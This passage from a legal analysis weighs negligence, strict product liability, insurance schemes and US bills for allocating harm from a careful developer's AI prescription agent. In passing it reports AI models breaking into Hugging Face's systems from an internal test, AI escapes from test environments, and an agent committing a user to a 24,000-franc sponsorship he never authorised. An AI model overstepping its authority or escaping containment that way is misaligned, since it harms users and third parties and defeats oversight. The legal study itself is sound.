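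The injured patient loses a negligence claim because nobody was careless. Assume again that one dangerous approval in ten causes £200,000 of harm and the others cause none. Five dangerous approvals a year then cause £100,000 of harm on average, or 5p for each of the agent's 2 million renewals. But without a rule that spreads the loss, about once every two years one patient bears the whole £200,000.

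### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union moves much of this loss to the developer. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market from December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defects even without proof that they were careless. Software counts as a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and AI developers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Products already on sale stay under the older rules, but software that is substantially updated counts as a new product.

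Only human beings can claim under the Directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it after OpenAI's models broke into its systems. They can claim for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. They cannot claim if their AI agent merely wastes their money.

The patient must still show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts also consider the needs of the people the product is meant for, which helps her, since many people on repeat prescriptions have weak kidneys. The developer will reply that one dangerous approval in 400,000 is far better than any doctor manages. UK Human Rights Blog calls the scheme "qualified strict liability" because this test brings back some of the questions courts ask in negligence cases.

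The Directive deals well with updates. Traditionally, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the product left the factory. A developer can no longer use this defence if the defect came from an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Every update is within the developer's control if the agent runs on its own servers. If customers install updates themselves, the developer has a better defence when a clinic ignores one.

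### Faults that nobody could have discovered

The Directive keeps a defence for undiscoverable defects, although member states may remove it. The developer must prove that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the developer still controlled it. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held, under the earlier directive, that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of the industry's usual practice.

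A developer may know that its agent sometimes approves a dangerous dose but be unable to find the cause. Mr Justice Burton faced a similar problem in the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), in which blood transfusions had infected patients with hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the development-risks defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even if nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in a 1995 case about a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack.

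On this reasoning, the prescription agent's developer could not use the defence, because not knowing which order will go wrong is much like not knowing which bag is infected. The developer could answer that an infected bag differs from a clean one, whereas every copy of the agent is the same. The defect would then be an underlying flaw that nobody knew about, perhaps a misreading of one abbreviation in kidney patients' notes.

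This answer probably fails too, because the flaw was discoverable. By the rule of three, 1.2 million test renewals would have a 95% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 400,000. Checking the answers at a minute each would take doctors 20,000 hours. A court might well find that a developer was not negligent for declining to pay for this, but the Directive's defence depends on whether anyone could have found the defect, regardless of whether the search was worth the expense.

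The defence should therefore apply narrowly, mainly to types of failure that no researcher had conceived of. Even for these, a developer that still controls its software loses the defence once somebody publishes the discovery of that type of failure.

Burton's approach may also have a weakness at an earlier stage, when the court decides whether the product was defective. He refused to consider at that stage whether the blood authority could have avoided the infections. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip, another English judge preferred a more flexible test, under which a court can consider the product's benefits and whether its risks were avoidable. A developer with a good safety record might therefore do better by denying that its agent is defective than by claiming that the defect was undiscoverable.

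### The British gap and *Rylands v Fletcher*

In Britain, the patient's claim would probably fail before any argument about defects, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally does not cover pure software. A patient in Lyon harmed by the same version of the agent could claim under the new EU rules. According to UK Human Rights Blog, the Law Commission's review of the Act may consider both the exclusion of software and the EU's changes, but the AI legislation the government mentioned in 2024 has not appeared.

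The blog also discusses whether judges could fill the gap by reviving a Victorian rule. John Rylands built a reservoir to supply his cotton mill. Workers excavating the bed found five old mineshafts, but nobody knew that the shafts had been badly filled or that they connected with a mine belonging to Thomas Fletcher. Water broke through in 1860 and again in 1861, and Fletcher had to close the mine. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, the House of Lords made Rylands pay although he had not known of the connection. The rule applies to anyone who brings onto his land, for his own purposes, something "likely to do mischief if it escapes".

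An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment fits those words surprisingly well, and a victim like Hugging Face may have no way to prove what went wrong inside the developer's systems. But later judges have confined the rule to isolated escapes from land and require the defendant to have foreseen the type of harm. The House of Lords has said that the rule does not cover personal injury. Even without that limit, the patient could not use the rule, because the prescription agent did not escape. The developer deliberately supplied it to clinics.

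UK Human Rights Blog argues that judges are unlikely to create a broader version, since most of the reported AI escapes could support a claim in negligence. It suggests that trespass to goods, which protects property against direct interference, might cover some of the rest, although no court has yet applied it to an unintentional intrusion into a database. Neither point helps a patient injured by a careful developer's AI, though both may reassure companies whose systems an agent has damaged.

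### Insurers that pay first

Parliament has already decided who pays when one kind of AI causes harm. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident in Great Britain while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims, including the person in the driving seat. Victims must show that the vehicle caused the accident, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer.

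This arrangement suits intermittent failures. A pedestrian will probably bring only one such claim in her life, while an insurer sees many, can compare them for a common cause, and has the money to hire engineers. The insurer can reduce or refuse payment to a policyholder who altered the software or failed to install an update he knew was critical for safety.

But the Act does not make manufacturers strictly liable. An insurer can recover from a manufacturer only under ordinary law, so if nobody was careless and the car was not defective, the loss stays with the insurer and ultimately with everyone who pays premiums. That is still much better than leaving it with the pedestrian. It also avoids the unfairness in the case of the lorry driver Tarleton, whose insurer had nothing to pay because he was not to blame.

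A similar scheme could cover prescription agents. Each clinic would insure its patients against the agent's errors, at an average cost of £250 a year before the insurer's expenses and profit.

### The case for keeping negligence

Many scholars want to replace negligence with a stricter rule for AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives what he calls a qualified defence of negligence for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build products like the prescription agent.

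His main argument concerns benefits that the developer is not paid for. A model that finds security flaws in software, for example, protects many people who never buy it. If the developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused but collected only part of the benefit, it might hold back a model that would do more good than harm. A negligence rule avoids this problem because a court can count those wider benefits when it decides what was reasonable.

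The argument is much weaker for a product with one commercial use. If doctors make 100 dangerous approvals a year in the same 2 million renewals, they cause £2 million of harm, compared with the agent's £100,000. The developer would pay for all the agent's harm under strict liability, while doctors pay only when they are careless. Even so, the developer would pay more than the doctors only if the doctors escaped liability for more than 95% of their harm. Herbosch (2025) similarly argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI's distinctive problems arise mainly in systems that are very complex or greatly benefit outsiders, and that most AI systems resemble traditional products.

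Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence covers more situations than product liability. Product liability normally requires a company to sell or distribute something, so it would not cover a dangerous internal test, a stolen model or many open-source releases. The breach of Hugging Face, for example, began in an internal test. Negligence's wider coverage is a good reason to keep it, but lawmakers could still add strict liability for products that companies sell. Ramakrishnan accepts that extending product liability to AI may be justified on balance, though he thinks the case for it is less certain than many scholars suppose.

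He would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Either version would help a patient if the developer had lost its records, but not the woman with weak kidneys, because the developer in her case can use its logs to prove that it was careful.

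### The case for strict liability

Supporters of strict liability start with the patient's ability to bear the loss. In *Escola v Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle broke in a waitress's hand, and the California Supreme Court upheld her award because a jury could infer that the company had been careless. Justice Traynor agreed with the result but would have made the company liable without any inference of carelessness. He reasoned that an injury can ruin one person, whereas a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. He added that the injured person can seldom identify the cause of the defect. The developer in the example could cover its whole bill by charging 5p more for each renewal.

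One reply is that courts are an expensive way to spread losses. Ramakrishnan mentions a proposal by Jin Yoshikawa for social insurance that would compensate people for AI injuries without a lawsuit. New Zealand has run such a scheme for accidents in general since 1974, and people it covers normally cannot sue for compensation. A scheme for AI injuries would pay the patient faster than a court. But if taxpayers fund it, the developer has no financial reason to reduce the number of dangerous approvals, so the scheme would need to charge developers according to the harm their products cause.

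The incentive to research new precautions is the better argument for strict liability. Suppose a £60,000 research project would find a way to prevent four of the five remaining dangerous approvals each year, avoiding £80,000 of harm in the first year. Under negligence, the patient has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and she cannot name one that nobody has invented. The developer can therefore skip the research and still be legally careful. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careful, so the research saves it money.

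Strict liability also reduces a company's incentive to stay ignorant of faults. Under a negligence rule, a company may lose a case because its engineer reported a dangerous fault. If the company has to pay whether or not it knew, the same report mostly helps it prevent the next injury. But the company might still hide evidence that its agent caused the harm, and Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Whichever rule the courts apply, he seems right to conclude that outside experts or government bodies need the power to check what developers are doing before anyone is hurt.

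The arguments for strict liability are stronger than those against it when a company sells an agent for a defined purpose and the agent can physically injure people. The developer chose the purpose, can estimate the failure rate and can include the cost of injuries in its price. Justice Lillie's contrast between a manufacturer and Jenner, who was only driving home, supports this. The case for strict liability is much less clear for the maker of the underlying model, because the maker cannot estimate the harm from uses it has never seen.

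### Dividing the loss

Strict liability leaves open which company should pay. The developer has most of the control over the agent and most of the information about its errors. The clinic controls how its staff use the agent and knows more about its own patients. The developer earns fees, and the clinic saves doctors' time. The patient benefits too, from quicker and probably safer renewals, but she has almost no control.

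Herbosch argues that the rules should reflect how much control the victim had. At one extreme, a driver chooses to use an automated car. At the other, a hospital patient may not know that an AI system is involved in her treatment. The woman in the example is close to the patient's position. She benefits from the agent, which is a reason for her to pay a few pence more for each renewal, but not to bear the whole loss when it fails.

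He also proposes that American courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a company is liable however careful it was. The developer would then bear the loss if it had trained its agent on too few kidney patients. But the patient would have to trace one wrong dose to a shortage of data, which may be impossible when the agent gets nearly all such orders right. The category also fits poorly, because a manufacturing defect normally affects only some copies of a product, while every copy of the agent has learned from the same data.

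*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) instead divides responsibility according to how the person and the agent were working together. If the person controlled each step, the agent was only a tool, and the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. If the person set the goal and the agent chose how to reach it, courts can borrow from the rules on independent contractors, which depend on who controlled the work. If the agent departed from the plan without checking with anyone, which Yao calls "autonomous drift", the case resembles that of an employee who leaves his work to pursue his own business, and whose employer is not normally liable. Strict product liability would then apply to the developer.

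One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to find him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman had authorised the approach to Davos but not the payment, and someone reading a log of the conversation could see where the agent went beyond what he had authorised.

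The framework works well for that kind of failure. It would also work if the prescription agent deleted a patient's scan from the calendar, because the clinic had asked the agent only to renew prescriptions. A wrong dose is harder to classify because the agent was doing the job the clinic gave it but did it badly, like a delivery driver who crashes on his normal route. Calling that drift would excuse the clinic too easily, while calling it joint work could make the clinic pay for an error it had no means of preventing. It is simpler to ask who could have reduced the number of wrong doses at the lowest cost, which will usually be the developer.

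As Yao explains, California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. A developer can still argue in its defense that it was careful.

### Contracts and insurance

The developer and the clinic can agree in their contract how to divide the loss. This matters most if the clinic owes its patients the duty that hospitals cannot pass on. Because nobody was at fault here, the clinic could not seek a contribution from the developer, and it would bear the loss unless the developer had promised to reimburse it.

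Many software contracts limit the supplier's liability, often to a year's fees. A clinic that pays £3 for each of 5,000 renewals a year spends £15,000, so if one serious injury cost it £200,000, that limit would leave it to cover £185,000 itself. English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but a clinic would be unwise to rely on this. Under the EU Directive, a developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured patient.

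Insurance can make either party's share affordable. An insurer with many drivers as customers can predict its costs fairly well because sudden illnesses strike drivers independently, but a bad update to an AI agent can affect every clinic on the same day. If an update caused 60 dangerous approvals in an afternoon, the insurer could expect about six serious injuries and a bill of £1.2 million, which is 12 years of average losses. Insurers will therefore want to limit the total they pay for one faulty version, and clinics should check that the limit is high enough.

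### What users know about AI errors

The patient's own conduct can also reduce her compensation. Under the rule of contributory negligence, an English court reduces the award to reflect her part in causing the harm. The EU Directive lets courts do the same, but a mistake by someone else, such as the pharmacist, does not reduce what the developer owes her. If the pharmacist told her to ring the clinic before taking the new dose and she ignored this, some reduction would be fair.

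AI companies may argue for a much broader reduction because everybody knows AI makes mistakes. In June 2026, a court in Munich rejected a similar argument from Google. The ruling does not bind courts in other countries, but they have good reason to be equally sceptical. A patient who knows that AI sometimes errs still does not know which dose is wrong, and she may have no way of checking. The argument also hurts the company that makes it, because if ordinary users know that the agent will sometimes be wrong, its developer knows it too and can hardly claim that the error was unforeseeable.

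A specific warning is different. If a user reads that an agent cannot calculate doses for people with kidney disease and uses it for that anyway, she has taken a risk she could have avoided.

### Proposals in the US Congress

American law could change, but most of the bills before Congress would not help a patient injured by a careful company's AI. In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" for AI developers. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that companies would have to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". According to 凤凰网科技's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a Reuters report, the commerce secretary could require developers to show that they had taken reasonable steps and could send government examiners to test their products. One patient's overdose is not a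 catastrophic risk in this sense, and a developer that took reasonable steps would have met the duty.

President Trump signalled that he would not sign new rules for AI. Talks on the proposal had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, said that any committee work on a bill would have to wait until after the November elections. Democrats then won both chambers. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing their own legislation for the Congress that begins in January, so the September draft may never reach a vote.

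Other members of Congress have proposed different rules:

- **Reckless companies:** Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) explains that Hawley wanted developers to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is worse than carelessness, so this would not reach a careful company.
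- **AI as a product:** The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. That would remove one obstacle for the patient, who would still have to prove a defect.
- **Claims by third parties:** The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would remove some of the obstacles that third parties face when they bring claims against developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

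At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. Of these proposals, his would help the woman with weak kidneys the most.

### Who pays for the patient's injury

The result for her depends heavily on which rule applies.

| Rule | Does she recover? | Who bears the £200,000? |
|---|---|---|
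| Negligence | No | She does, apart from any sick pay or insurance she has |
| A duty that the clinic cannot pass on | Probably, if the clinic owes one | The clinic, unless its contract makes the developer repay it |
| The EU Directive | Yes, if the court finds a defect | The developer |
| A scheme like the one for automated vehicles | Yes, because the logs show that the agent made the error | The clinic's insurer, and all the clinics through their premiums |

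Under negligence, the developer keeps its fees from 2 million renewals a year and pays nothing for injuries that happen despite its reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays £200,000 about once every two years and recovers the money by charging 5p more for each renewal. The clinic pays nothing beyond the higher price.

The loss should be divided differently if the clinic had switched off a free warning that would have caught the dose. The clinic would then have been careless, and the patient could sue it in negligence. Under the EU Directive, she could still recover full compensation from the developer, which could seek a contribution from the clinic. The clinic should bear a large part of the loss, because it could have prevented the injury by leaving the warning on. The developer should still bear some of the loss if it made the warning easy to switch off and knew that clinics were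 doing so.
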